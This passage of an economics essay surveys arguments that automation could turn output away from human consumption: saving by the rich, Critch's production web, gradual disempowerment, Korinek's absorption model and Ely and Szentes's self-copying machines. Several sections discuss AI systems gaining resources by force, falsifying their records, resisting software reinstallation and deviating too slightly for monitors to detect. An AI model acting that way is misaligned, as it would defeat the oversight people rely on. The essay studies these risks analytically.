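This distinction matters for the consumption share. A house that doubles in price makes its owner richer without using any steel or labour, but when a company keeps its profits and spends them on machines, it uses resources that could have gone to consumption. Fagereng and colleagues count those profits as ordinary saving by the company's owners. The evidence is weakest for the richest 1%, who matter most to the argument, because their saving rate depends heavily on that choice. It averages about 20% if it includes the profits kept by all the companies they own, and about minus 10% if it includes only those kept by unlisted companies they own directly.

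Two other findings in the Norwegian study count against this view. Fagereng and colleagues could explain the overall pattern with ordinary preferences, without assuming that people want wealth for itself, although they don't rule that out. They also grouped households by how much each had saved in at least four earlier years. The groups had similar saving rates afterwards, and the biggest past savers were not consistently the biggest savers later. Selection by saving rate requires people to keep saving at a high rate for decades. But Norwegians hold most of their wealth in housing and have a generous welfare state, and a few exceptional savers would hardly affect figures for typical households.

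American figures suggest a steeper pattern. The economist Amir Sufi cites a 2004 study by Karen Dynan, Jonathan Skinner and Stephen Zeldes in which saving rose from 17% of income for people between the 60th and 80th percentiles to 51% for the top 1%. The study grouped people by current income, so the groups include people having an unusually good year, who would save more of it anyway. *The distribution of capital gains in the United States* (Campbell, Robbins and Wylde, 2025) reports that 45.3% of capital gains go to the top 1%. Owners sell so little that they pay an effective tax rate of 5% on these gains.

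The savings of the rich can fund other people's borrowing instead of new machines. Mian, Straub and Sufi (2020), in *The Saving Glut of the Rich*, combined national accounts with tax records and traced savings through banks and funds to the final borrowers. Annual saving by the top 1% has risen by 3 to 4% of national income since the early 1980s, but investment did not rise with it. Instead, the poorer 90% and the government saved less or borrowed more, and about half of the financial assets the rich accumulated were claims on household and government debt. *Fiscal Policy and the Saving Glut of the Rich* attributes part of the build-up to the government's choice to move from paying for redistribution through inflation to paying for it with debt, which top earners bought.

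Over those four decades, much of the extra saving by the rich paid for other people's consumption. Mian (2026) argues in *The Debt-Inequality Cycle* that governments must run lasting deficits to prevent recessions when the rich save this much. This helps explain how American consumption could stay high as a share of output while the labour share fell. The pattern may not survive full automation, because few people would lend to a government at 4% if they could earn 20% by investing in robots. But it does show that a high saving rate at the top displaces consumption only when savers have a more attractive use for their money than lending it to people who will spend it.

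### Death, heirs and the need for an audience

Imas had two further objections. The first was that rich industrialists have always eventually died, and many built libraries while they were alive. The second was that they usually wanted other people's admiration, so they bought or built things that others could see. Imas conceded that Patel's story is "totally right" if someone simply wants to accumulate, but considered this preference unusual. Imas had no answer to the possibility that a few people with this preference could come to own most of the wealth.

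Trammell replied that such exceptions have always existed and have failed to take over only because something broke up their fortunes. Their children squandered the money, or their foundations spent it. Patel added that before index funds existed, which hold a small piece of every large company, the heirs of someone like John D. Rockefeller had no easy way to keep pace with the economy. A family that missed the few firms behind most of the growth would have fallen behind.

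How much of the fortune must be broken up also depends on the return. In the example with a 20% return, the saver's wealth grows 25-fold relative to other owners' in 30 years, so each generation would have to lose 96% of the fortune to keep its share of wealth from rising. At a 5% return the factor is 2.4, and losing 58% would be enough. Careless heirs and a few large donations can plausibly cause a 58% loss, which may be why no family has taken over so far, but a 96% loss would be much harder to reach this way.

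Several changes could also make fortunes last longer. People might live much longer, or indefinitely. Parents can already put money into trusts that forbid their descendants to spend it quickly, and Trammell and Patel expect more parents to do so once a family that spends its capital can no longer earn it back by working. American foundations must pay out at least 5% of their assets a year, but one that earned 20% could obey the rule and still grow by about 15%. But one or two centuries ago, most Western countries abolished the legal device that kept estates whole down a family line, so governments can also end such arrangements. Index funds don't particularly favour accumulators, since anyone with savings can buy them.

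Each of the seven founders of the AI company Anthropic has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, as Fortune reported in October 2026 in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*. If they do so, it would support Imas's view of what very rich people want. But the saver in the example could give away that much and, if the recipients spent it, regain their position relative to other owners in about 15 years. The effect would also depend on who received the money, since a foundation that spends slowly can itself accumulate wealth. And the founders can give away their shares without losing their joint majority of votes on most company matters, so they could disperse their wealth and still decide what the company builds.

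The need for an audience is a weaker obstacle, because it forces people to make things the public values only if they want the public's admiration. Someone who wants to beat one rival needs only that rival to notice.

All these calculations assume that the law protects the winner's property for decades or centuries. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi calls this one of several unstated and doubtful premises, and thinks AI systems would be more likely than human heirs to end up with the capital. A public that still controlled its government would also have strong reasons to tax a person who owned half of everything.

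### What would settle the matter

A fall in returns would help distinguish patient savers, who would start to withdraw and spend their money, from accumulators, who would keep building. The next long slump in returns on AI investment would therefore be informative, particularly at companies whose founders can decide alone whether to pay out profits. Even then, a founder might keep building because they expect returns to recover.

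Economists could also follow the largest fortunes for several decades, counting the profits that companies keep, and measure how much survives each death and each large donation. Norway's records nearly allow this, though only for one small country. If the same people or trusts kept saving most of their income, and each death or donation reduced their share of total wealth by less than it had grown since the last one, their share would rise over time. If their saving rates drifted back towards the average, as they seem to do among ordinary Norwegians, no one would save more than others for long enough to own most of the wealth.

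It is harder to predict what people would do with fortunes a thousand times larger than today's and new things to spend them on. Carroll's evidence comes from people who could already buy almost anything on sale, but inventions such as a treatment for ageing might persuade even them to spend.

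## The view that machines and firms will become the main claimants on output

Several writers on AI think production could turn away from human consumption, with machines and firms using most of the output, even if nobody wants or chooses that result. Companies would automate because their rivals did, and owners and officials would defer to software that made better decisions than they did.

### Companies that sell to each other

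The psychiatrist Scott Alexander described such an economy in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. It begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The people involved take part for reasons such as feeding a family or saving for retirement, and the batteries help a parent drive a child to sport. Then the company replaces its inventor with a design algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with software, and each change raises profits. An automated fund buys the shares. Finally, the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between automated factories. If this happened everywhere, output would keep growing but would have nothing to do with what people want.

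Alexander objected that the first companies had to sell to people, and later ones sold to people or to companies that did, so every chain of orders should end with a person. Chains of shareholders should also end with people. Alexander thought these chains could break only by accident. For example, a company that turns steel into mining robots and a company that uses mining robots to produce steel might end up supplying only each other. Small errors might also accumulate. If a hundred companies stand between a mine and a household, and each passes on 99% of what its customer wants, only 37% of what the household wants reaches the mine.

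That calculation overstates the danger, because customers correct errors. A steel mill that receives the wrong ore stops paying for it. Errors accumulate only where buyers can't tell what they are getting, and such cases could become more common if software does the buying. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, consider AI systems that shop for people but know their preferences imperfectly. In a large market, independent and random mistakes cancel out, and prices still reflect what people want. But if the software favours certain marketplaces, or a seller learns to manipulate it, the mistakes are all biased in the same direction, and prices would lead firms to make things that people don't want.

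### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) gives a constant cause, competition, in place of Alexander's accidents. In Critch's story, software that advises managers becomes good enough to do their jobs, and companies that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities can negotiate faster with each other than with companies run by people, so they trade increasingly among themselves, and robot makers join them. Critch calls this group the production web. Eventually it needs no supplies from outside, and its human workers leave with generous retirement packages.

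At this point, people are richer than ever, because the web sells them enormous quantities of goods very cheaply. The web is hard to stop because competition law is built around harm to consumers, who are doing well, and because countries with strict rules fall behind countries with loose ones. The share of output going to people falls only after the companies no longer need public goodwill. Eventually the companies use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines don't.

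Critch tells the story several times with the steps changed. In one version AI replaces engineers before managers, and in another the banks keep up by automating. The ending stays the same because the pressure to produce faster doesn't depend on who automates first. Critch concludes that fixing one company or one AI system wouldn't be enough to prevent it. The versions aren't independent evidence, since Critch wrote all of them, but they show why high household consumption would be weak reassurance, because in every version people do very well until late in the story.

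The story is least convincing about the companies' goals. Critch describes each company as roughly maximising production in its industry, but shareholders would have asked for profits. When critics pressed this point, Critch replied that the software in charge would closely follow its board's instructions. Boards would tell the software to consult them less often, because consultation slows the company down, but each would wish that the others would stop doing this. On this account, the problem arises because the boards fail to reach an agreement they would all prefer, and a law could impose that agreement.

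### From delegation to disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to governments and culture as well as companies. They argue that people lose influence because machines become better alternatives to them in almost every role.

In the economy, this starts when competition pushes firms to delegate decisions to AI. A firm that leaves purchasing, design and hiring to AI can act faster and more cheaply than one that waits for its managers, so the slower firm has to follow or lose business. Human checks may survive for a while. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which the final decision should go to whoever corrects the most errors for each new one they introduce. They think this is probably still a person, but that further progress could give AI the final decision or remove people altogether. They also cite a fact-checking experiment in which letting the AI decide alone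 whenever it was confident enough was close to optimal.

As AI gets cheaper, wages fall, and households have less money to influence what firms make. They also lose influence as workers and taxpayers. An employer who needs workers has to keep them healthy, trained and willing to turn up, and a government that taxes wages has a similar interest. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is much of the reason institutions serve people, and that automation would remove it.

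AI systems then begin to decide what to invest in. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, explain why owners might want them to. A plant manager knows many things that are hard to write down, so it makes sense for the manager to make the decisions that depend on them. AI can record more of that knowledge and process much more information at once, which weakens the case for leaving those decisions to the manager. AI might then fund another data centre instead of a housing estate because the data centre would earn more. Each such choice could be right for the owner, even as a growing share of new capital went to supplying other machines.

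At this stage the disempowerment is only relative, since people could still be much richer than today. It would become absolute if firms run by AI later outbid people for necessities.

Governments would normally step in before that happened. Kulveit and colleagues expect them to become less willing to do so, because a state funded by taxes on automated firms needs its citizens less. Those firms could also spend their wealth on lobbying and persuasion. People's losses of economic, political and cultural influence would therefore reinforce each other. But this feedback could also work in people's favour, since they begin with votes, property and armies, and could use each to protect the others. The argument is incomplete without a reason why the harmful feedback would be stronger, and competition provides one only where governments fail to restrain it.

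### Korinek's model of humans and machines

The economist Anton Korinek proposed a model in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018) that makes some of these claims more precise. Economists usually treat people as agents and machines as objects, so they call spending on people consumption and spending on machines investment. Korinek instead treats both as entities that use output to maintain, improve or multiply themselves, and calls this absorption. Both also supply labour, behave as if they had preferences, and grow or shrink in number according to how much they absorb. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," Korinek told the Darden School of Business, "but the basic economic function is the same."

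The economy has to satisfy

X^h + X^m = Y = F(A^h L^h, A^m L^m, T)

X^h and X^m are the amounts of output that humans and machines absorb, and they sum to total output, Y. L^h and L^m are the amounts of human and machine labour, and A^h and A^m are the productivity of a unit of each. T is an input in fixed supply, such as land or energy, and F is the function that relates inputs to output.

Whoever owns the scarcest input tends to collect the most income. In NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek writes that land was the bottleneck before industrialisation, and labour was not especially valuable. Machines and better technology then made labour the bottleneck. If machines could replace labour too, something like land or energy could become the bottleneck again.

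A fixed T also limits how many humans and machines the economy can support. Korinek's frontier shows every efficient combination that it could support permanently. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, works this out for machines that do the same work as people:

Y = T^α (A^h L^h + A^m L^m)^(1−α)

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of the fixed input. Starting without any machines, adding some helps people if

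(1 − α) × A^m ÷ s^m > A^h ÷ s^h

where s^h and s^m are the upkeep of one person and one machine. The condition holds when a machine adds more output than it uses. The factor of 1 − α is there because people already work the land, so one more worker of either kind adds less than the average.

The table applies the model to an example in which land is the fixed input, α is one half, and every person or machine needs one unit of output for upkeep. Each person has a productivity of 1, and the land can support 100 people without machines. In this case, machines help people only if they are more than twice as productive as people.

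| Case | People | Machines | Output | People's share of the land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| Machines as productive as people | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| Machines four times as productive, best case for people | 133 | 67 | 200 | 100% |
| The same machines, with people owning less | 50 | 308 | 358 | 24% |
| The same machines, without people | 0 | 400 | 400 | 0% |

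When machines are only as productive as people, every machine takes the place of one person. When machines are four times as productive as people, the economy can support a third more people than before, but only if people own all the land. Competition from machines halves people's wages, but total rent doubles, which more than makes up for the loss.

The 67th machine adds about as much output as it uses. Each machine after that uses more than it adds, which leaves less output for people. Total output still rises through the last row, where no people are left.

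This version of the model uses the economist Thomas Malthus's 1798 assumption that population grows until incomes only just cover subsistence. Modern populations don't behave this way, but because each person in the model uses one unit of output, the column for people can also be read as total human consumption.

In the best case for people, machines receive only their upkeep. Korinek notes that people could then own the machines, or the machines could be "emancipated but broke". Machines could improve their position through the market by being more productive or more patient than people. A firm run by AI could be the ideal patient saver, because it need not grow old or leave its fortune to heirs who might squander it. Korinek adds that machines could gain resources outside the market, through superior intelligence or by force.

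Korinek then concludes that if machines keep becoming more productive, the value of human labour and the size of the human population both fall towards zero, with three exceptions. The economy could stay at the point that is best for people, with machines having no property rights. Machines might have no use for the scarce inputs that go into human goods. Or human labour might remain essential for something that machines need.

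In the simple example, however, people can survive without meeting any of these conditions. If they keep 24% of the land while machines go from four times as productive as people to ten times, the number of people the economy can support rises from 50 to about 113. People would die out only if they kept losing land, either by selling it or by having it taken. Their share of the land therefore matters more than how productive the machines become, and Korinek's policy proposals include reserving some property for humans.

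Korinek also concludes that "an economy of the machines by the machines for the machines is possible". The last row of the table is an economy of this kind, in which output maintains 400 machines that produce the same output again. This example shows that such an economy is consistent and could sustain itself, but not how an economy that people own would become one.

### How much machines absorb today

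Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, used national accounts for the second quarter of 2018 to estimate human and machine absorption in the United States. The paper counted consumption (68% of GDP) as human absorption, investment (18%) as machine absorption, and government spending (17%) as shared between the two. These add up to more than 100% because the country imported more than it exported.

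The figure for machines is rough. It includes new houses but leaves out most of what software and computers use, such as electricity, because firms count this as a running cost. It also counts together machines that help people, like the first 67 in the example, and machines that take from them, like the 308th.

Korinek saw early signs of machine agents in the falling labour share, the rising pay of programmers, the rising price of land in Silicon Valley, and the growing savings of technology companies. All of these would also appear if technology companies were good at selling things people wanted.

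In the framework, people spend much of their money on other people's labour, while machines mostly need goods that other machines can make. The prices of those goods fall faster, so a given income buys more growth for machines than for people. A firm that spent all its income on chips could expand much faster than a household with the same income could improve its standard of living.

### Whether machines need wants of their own

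Korinek argues that a machine doesn't have to be conscious to absorb resources. A computer virus, for example, can use a great deal of computing power without wanting it. He is answering the objection that it seems odd to call a machine a claimant if it wants nothing, since a tractor uses fuel but farming isn't for the benefit of tractors.

Something without feelings can take resources from people, as a computer virus does. But a virus spreads because someone wrote it to spread, and a tractor stops when its owner stops buying fuel. Machines would become claimants in the relevant sense only if something kept adding more of them after they stopped being worthwhile for people.

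Competition between firms could make machines and firms the main claimants on output. AI systems with goals of their own could do the same, because surviving and gathering resources helps with almost any goal. Korinek takes this point from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The evidence that today's systems have something like goals is mixed. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which language models made choices as if they had consistent preferences, and later work that disputes whether those preferences are stable.

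### What shareholders could still do

If people own the companies, they can dismiss managers, sell their shares or demand dividends. Competition alone wouldn't take these powers away. A company that plans to pay its owners in thirty years can meanwhile invest just as much as one that never will. Even paying regular dividends needn't ruin a company. If doing so meant it grew by 19% a year while a rival of the same initial size grew by 20%, it would still be 85% of the rival's size after 20 years and 43% after a century. That decline would be slow enough for human owners to notice and respond.

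Tom Davidson makes a broader version of this objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that human cultures have had to keep people productive, and therefore alive, and that automation would remove this constraint. But he finds gradual disempowerment convincing only if AI systems fail to do what their owners want, or if a few people gain control of everyone else. Otherwise, people could have AI systems invest for them, much as they use fund managers today.

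Kulveit replies that formal ownership may not bring real control. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects British taxes in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in what they are or how the government spends them. Shareholders might similarly own a company whose decisions they couldn't follow or change. The example supports the argument less than it seems to, because people who wanted power for themselves took it from English kings through a civil war, an execution and a deposition, and the kings knew they were losing it.

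Today's shareholders might also fall behind if AI creates new kinds of capital that they don't own. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, points out that factories grew so much faster than landed estates that industrialists who began with little quickly became richer than the old landowners. But the industrialists were people too, so this precedent shows one group of human owners displacing another. It supports the idea of machines as claimants only if the new capital belongs to nobody, or to AI systems themselves. Hadfield and Koh discuss giving AI agents legal personhood so that people could sue them, which would require the agents to hold assets in their own names.

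The end of wages would make any mistake about ownership more serious, because people could no longer earn back what they had lost.

### Whether a firm that serves nobody can earn anything

Companies need customers to survive, but those customers can be other companies, so companies don't necessarily have to serve people. In Alexander's example, two companies supply each other with steel and mining robots. Suppose that each robot takes two tonnes of steel to build and digs up enough ore for three tonnes before it wears out. If all the steel goes into new robots, their number rises by half with each generation, and no person has to buy anything. If each robot yields only one tonne, the two companies can't continue without money from outside.

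A real loop of this kind would also need suppliers of energy, land, spare parts and many other inputs. Alexander wasn't sure that a whole economy could form one. Critch's production web is more plausible because it contains many industries and develops from companies that once sold to people.

The more serious difficulty is that a loop that makes a surplus has owners. If they are people, they can take the surplus out and spend it, and the loop will grow only as fast as they allow. They might leave the surplus in because they want to accumulate wealth, because they no longer control the companies, or because they fear falling behind competitors. The economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes leave such owners out of their model, in which selection among self-copying machines drives human consumption to zero.

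## A model in which self-copying machines drive human consumption to zero

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes how a market economy could turn into the machine-only economy that Korinek considered possible. In the model, people own every firm and all the electricity, markets are competitive, and nobody wants wealth for its own sake. Human consumption still falls to zero, because machines that make extra copies of themselves become more common with each generation, and buyers can't reliably tell them from ordinary ones.

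### The economy and its best plan

Hardware (H) and electricity (E) produce output, F(H, E). The supply of electricity is fixed at one unit, because natural resources are limited. Output can become either new hardware or consumption goods. Hardware lasts for one period, so the economy has to replace all of it each time, and people consume what is left:

C = F(H, 1) − H

The best plan is to add machines until the last one produces just enough to replace itself. This is the golden rule of saving in an economy that isn't growing.

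Suppose, for example, that output is 4H/(H + 1). This formula relaxes one of Ely and Szentes's technical assumptions, that the first tiny amount of an input is infinitely productive, but this doesn't affect what follows.

| Plan | Machines | Output | Used to replace machines | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few machines | 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Best for people | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Too many machines | 2 | 2.67 | 2 | 0.67 |
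| Machines make only machines | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Gross output is 50% higher in the last row than under the best plan, so a statistician who valued everything at the old prices would report strong growth. Net output, which subtracts the machines that wore out, equals consumption in this economy, so it would show the fall in consumption.

### Machines that copy their own software

In Ely and Szentes's model, the software in each machine sets how much of the machine's output is hardware, a choice each firm would make if people ran the firms directly. The software contains a number, h. The machine first makes h copies of itself, all with the same software, and then turns any remaining output into consumption goods. The firm controls only how much electricity the machine gets. Ely and Szentes have in mind robots that build robots and, more loosely, AI that helps to train AI.

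An ordinary machine has an h of 1. Under the best plan in the example, it receives one unit of electricity and produces two units of output: one copy of itself and one unit of consumption goods.

The model is in equilibrium when firms and households, taking prices as given, want to buy exactly what is on sale, and no firm makes a profit that would attract competitors. Ely and Szentes test whether an equilibrium is stable by imagining that a copying error gives a few machines a different h. These altered machines are too rare at first to affect prices. If they multiply faster than ordinary machines, the equilibrium is unstable.

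Suppose buyers know nothing about the software, so every machine gets the same amount of electricity. The table starts with one altered machine for every thousand ordinary ones, and each altered machine makes 1.1 copies of itself if it has enough electricity.

| Generation | Ordinary machines | Altered machines | Output | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.001 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.12 | 2.11 | 0.98 |
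| 60 | 1 | 0.30 | 2.26 | 0.93 |
| 70 | 1 | 0.79 | 2.57 | 0.70 |
| 80 | 1 | 1.91 | 2.98 | 0.02 |
| 90 | 1 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 |

The ordinary machines never disappear, but they stop producing anything for people. As the altered machines multiply, each machine gets less electricity, until it can make only a single copy of itself. An ordinary machine makes that copy before it makes any consumption goods, so human consumption falls to zero even though a third of the machines still have unaltered software.

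### When buyers can read the software

If buyers can see exactly what software a machine has, each type can have its own price. Suppose machines with an h above 1 sell for nothing. In the example, electricity costs 1 per unit, and a machine that makes 1.1 copies turns one unit of electricity into worthless copies and 0.9 units of consumption goods. Running the machine would lose money, so its owner leaves it switched off. It therefore makes no copies, and its type dies out.

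Ely and Szentes prove that with perfect transparency every market equilibrium gives people the highest possible consumption, but that only some of these equilibria are stable. If all machines sell for 1 regardless of their software, the owner of an altered machine loses nothing, because an extra copy sells for as much as the consumption goods it replaced. Altered machines then spread even though buyers can see the alterations. Transparency therefore protects people only if buyers expect later buyers to refuse altered machines too.

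### When buyers' information is slightly wrong

The main theorem covers the more realistic case in which buyers have some but imperfect information about each machine. Before buying a machine, they see a reading of how many copies its producer made, with a random error of up to *a* in either direction. In the efficient equilibrium, every producer makes one copy, so any reading between 1 − *a* and 1 + *a* looks normal. Buyers assume that machines with readings in this range are ordinary and pay the same price for all of them.

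From one generation to the next, the number of altered machines grows by a factor of at least

h × G(1 + a − h)

where G(x) is the probability that the error is below x, so the second term is the chance that the reading looks normal. The factor is a minimum because it assumes that buyers scrap every machine with an abnormal reading.

The next table assumes that the likelihood of an error falls steadily with its size, reaching zero at the maximum error of 0.1.

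| Extra copies per machine | Chance of an abnormal reading | Change in numbers per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | −45% |
| 5% | 12.5% | −8% |
| 2% | 2% | −0.04% |
| 1% | 0.5% | +0.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | +0.1% |

Halving the number of extra copies halves a machine's advantage in copying but cuts its chance of detection by three quarters. Buyers easily catch the machines that deviate most, while a small enough deviation always goes undetected. More accurate readings make that deviation smaller without eliminating it. Ely and Szentes conclude that unless transparency is perfect, the only stable equilibrium is one in which machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

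That equilibrium is stable because electricity is spread so thinly that no machine can make more than one copy. Software with a higher h gains no advantage, and machines with an h below 1 die out. An ordinary machine could still supply people if it got more electricity, but with so little it makes one copy like the rest, so buyers can't distinguish it from the others. Machines and electricity both have a price of zero because neither yields anything people want.

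Ely and Szentes show that when errors are small and copy themselves, customers may be unable to correct them by refusing to pay for the wrong goods. This responds to a natural objection to Scott Alexander's story of an automated economy, which is that customers would correct errors in this way.

### How soon, and with what kind of error

The theorem establishes where the economy ends up, but does not establish how long that takes. In the last table, the most successful altered machines grow by about 0.5% per generation. If they started as one in a million, they would need about 2,800 generations to match the number of ordinary machines, which is about 230 years if a generation takes a month and less than eight years if it takes a day. Readings ten times as accurate would slow this process about a hundredfold. Imperfect monitoring could therefore protect people for a very long time, although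 altered machines would spread faster if buyers tolerated some abnormal readings.

The result also depends on the type of error, and not every imperfection is fatal. Ely and Szentes assume that the probability of an error changes smoothly, which rules out errors that are equally likely anywhere up to the maximum. With such errors, a machine that made 1% extra copies would give an abnormal reading 5% of the time, ten times as often as in the table. If buyers scrapped every machine that gave an abnormal reading, its numbers would shrink by 4% per generation.

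A more important assumption is that buyers judge each machine by a single reading. A 1% deviation is hard to detect that way, but with the errors in the table, about 150 readings from machines with the same software would be enough to distinguish an average of 1.01 copies from an average of 1. Buyers would need to know which machines were related and have a reason to care. In the model they often have no reason, because a buyer who can resell the extra copies at full price loses nothing.

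### Copying errors, redesign and recall

Ely and Szentes assume that machines pass on their software with occasional small errors, and that people can't modify it. Both assumptions are doubtful for today's AI. Hintze (2026) notes in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that copying a language model's file gives an exact duplicate, so models that multiply in this way don't evolve.

New variants would then come mainly from people who rewrite or retrain the software. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich compare this to domesticating animals. Developers choose which systems to keep, borrow improvements from rivals and sometimes redesign a system from scratch, so selection can favour obedience as easily as selfishness. Boudry and Friederich are answering the broader claim that competition will make AI systems selfish, but their argument applies here too. They agree that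 AI systems that went "feral" and multiplied without human supervision would be very dangerous.

But human designers aren't always a safeguard. A company that earns money from each copy of its software has a motive to write software that orders slightly more copies than its users need. The extra orders would have the same effect as a copying error, and the company wouldn't want to correct them.

The biologists and computer scientists Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that controlled breeding can go wrong too, because people have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, and testing may miss rare but catastrophic failures. This differs from the concern in Ely and Szentes's model, where machines constantly make a few extra copies and so leave a pattern that better statistics would find. A machine that behaves perfectly until a disastrous failure leaves no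 such pattern.

Suppose owners reinstalled the original software on one randomly chosen machine in every 200 each generation, without checking which ones were altered. If buyers also scrapped machines with abnormal readings, every type of altered machine in the last table would die out. Buyers would remove the large deviations, and random reinstallation would remove the small ones before they could multiply. For this to work, someone must have kept a clean copy of the software, and the machines must accept it.

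This seriously weakens the model as a forecast, because software companies routinely update their products. The weakness matters less if AI systems learn to resist changes or if nobody knows which version was right.

### A missing regulator and passive consumers

Each firm in the model has little reason to pay for such reinstallation, because most of the benefit goes to other people. A regulator could require it, but the model doesn't include one. Hadfield and Koh discuss institutions that might do this job, including registration of AI agents, records of what each has done, and licences that require testing before use. A register would let buyers combine readings from related machines. Hadfield and Koh also warn that AI agents might erase or falsify their records. Ely and Szentes's model allows for noisy readings but assumes that the machines can't tamper with them, which is too optimistic.

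Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have a reproducible way to decide when an AI system can evolve enough to need special controls. In the model of self-copying machines, a natural warning sign would be a type of machine that keeps leaving more than one successor on average when no one ordered the extra ones.

Consumers in the model only own the firms and the electricity, sell all the electricity at any price, and buy consumption goods with the proceeds. In reality, people would use electricity directly for heating and cooking if selling it brought them nothing. They could also agree to switch the machines off. By generation 80 in the earlier example, they would lose only the 0.02 units of consumption that they still received. At generation 70, when the danger is already clear, they would have to give up 0.70 units until they had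 built replacements. This larger loss would make it harder to agree on a shutdown at generation 70, even though more consumption could still be saved then.

Ely and Szentes assume that people keep control of the electricity, which they describe as apparently the best case for humans. The theorem shows that firms acting separately might not use that control to protect human consumption, but it doesn't show that people acting together would also fail to protect it.

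### What other economists have made of it

Hadfield and Koh described the model in the September 2025 draft of their survey as a "stark failure of the first welfare theorem", the standard result that in a competitive market, no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. They thought it could add to the damage from AI shoppers that misjudge what their owners want. They removed this discussion from the December 2025 version without giving a reason, so the removal isn't evidence that they found a mistake.

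*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution about an earlier draft, welcomes the attempt to model such fears formally and suggests three changes. The first is to let costs rise as machines multiply. This might not help people much, because the fixed supply of electricity already limits the number of machines in the model, and consumption still goes to zero. The second is to let people offer the machines better contracts, instead of only destroying the altered ones they detect. This could work for AI systems that respond to rewards, but not for a machine that follows a fixed number. The third is to consider machines that multiply at the expense of other machines instead of people.

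Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, don't build on Ely and Szentes, but they study a similar process in which people do respond. Related AI systems share software and computing centres, so a fault can disable all of them at once, and people then decide which ones to restore. Systems that spend some of their resources on serving people grow more slowly in normal times but get more help after a failure. A mixture of service and self-copying can therefore outgrow pure self-copying. If this help is all that people offer, selection favours the following share of service:

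share = p ÷ c − (1 − p)(1 − s + k) ÷ (2s − 1)

Here p is the chance of a shared failure in each generation, and c is the fraction of a system's resources that serving people uses up. People restore a system that served them with probability s, and one that didn't with probability 1 − s, where s is more than one half. k is the AI systems' capacity to restore themselves, relative to people's capacity to restore them. If the formula gives a negative number, the share is zero.

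Suppose p is 10% and c is 20%. If people never make mistakes and AI systems can't restore themselves, selection favours spending half of all activity on service. If people are right only 90% of the time, the share falls to 39%. If AI systems also have a fifth of people's capacity to restore AI systems, the share falls to 16%. It reaches zero when they have just over a third of that capacity.

So imperfect information reduces service to people in this model without necessarily ending it, unlike in Ely and Szentes's model. This is because AI systems in Lo and Zhao's model need something from people that they can't get by copying themselves. But Lo and Zhao don't model markets or prices, and they assume how much AI activity helps or harms people rather than deriving it. Their result therefore shows how the zero-consumption outcome could be avoided, but it doesn't disprove the theorem.

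This way out may also fail. Lo and Zhao find that checking which systems deserve help takes effort, while everyone shares the benefits, so people are tempted to leave it to others. A growing number of AI systems can also spread people's limited help too thinly to affect how the systems behave. Even if some service survives, it may not be enough to stop the human population from shrinking. But if AI systems can't recover from failures without people, a shrinking human population weakens them too, and in Lo and Zhao's model they can't drive that population to zero.

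## Whether production can grow without human buyers

The production web and the self-copying machines both require production to continue after most people have stopped buying. Many people think this is impossible, because firms that replace their workers also lose their customers. Mao's *Beyond AI Taking Jobs* (2025) cites the union leader Walter Reuther's quip to Henry Ford that robots don't buy cars. If this objection is right, the economy would shrink long before machines could absorb most of its output.

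### The case that an economy needs customers

The Swiss economist Sismondi made the argument in 1819, when British manufacturers were struggling to sell what they made. A factory owner who replaces workers with machines saves their wages, but those wages had paid for other factories' goods. If every owner does the same, they all lose sales. Sismondi was answering economists who cared more about a country's profits than about how many people it employed. He wrote that, by their logic, the ideal would be for the king to live alone on the island, turning a crank that made automata do all of England's work.

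The standard answer was Say's law, which holds that supply creates its own demand. Kotlikoff explains it in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?* with the example of Joe, who makes shoes, and Sally, who makes pizza. By making shoes, Joe gains something to exchange for Sally's pizza, so what he supplies equals what he can demand. But if neither is sure that the other will want to trade, both may stop making shoes and pizza and pick berries instead.

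In *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913), Rosa Luxemburg asked who buys the extra goods in a growing economy that contains only workers and capitalists. Workers can spend no more than their wages. Capitalists could consume the rest, but then they would have nothing to reinvest. If they buy new machines instead, they will have even more goods to sell the next year. Luxemburg concluded that capitalism can grow only by selling to people outside it, such as peasants and colonies, and must break down when it runs out of them.

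Martin Ford applied Sismondi's reasoning to computers in *The Lights in the Tunnel*, predicting that a mass-market economy would decline once automation had taken most jobs. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas illustrates the idea with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners. Each owner wants at most 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing, so they can't buy anything. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners want at most 200 in total, so most of the machines stand idle.

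The island's workers have lost their income whether the machines stand idle or build more machines. So even if the objection is right, people who live on wages have little reason to find it reassuring.

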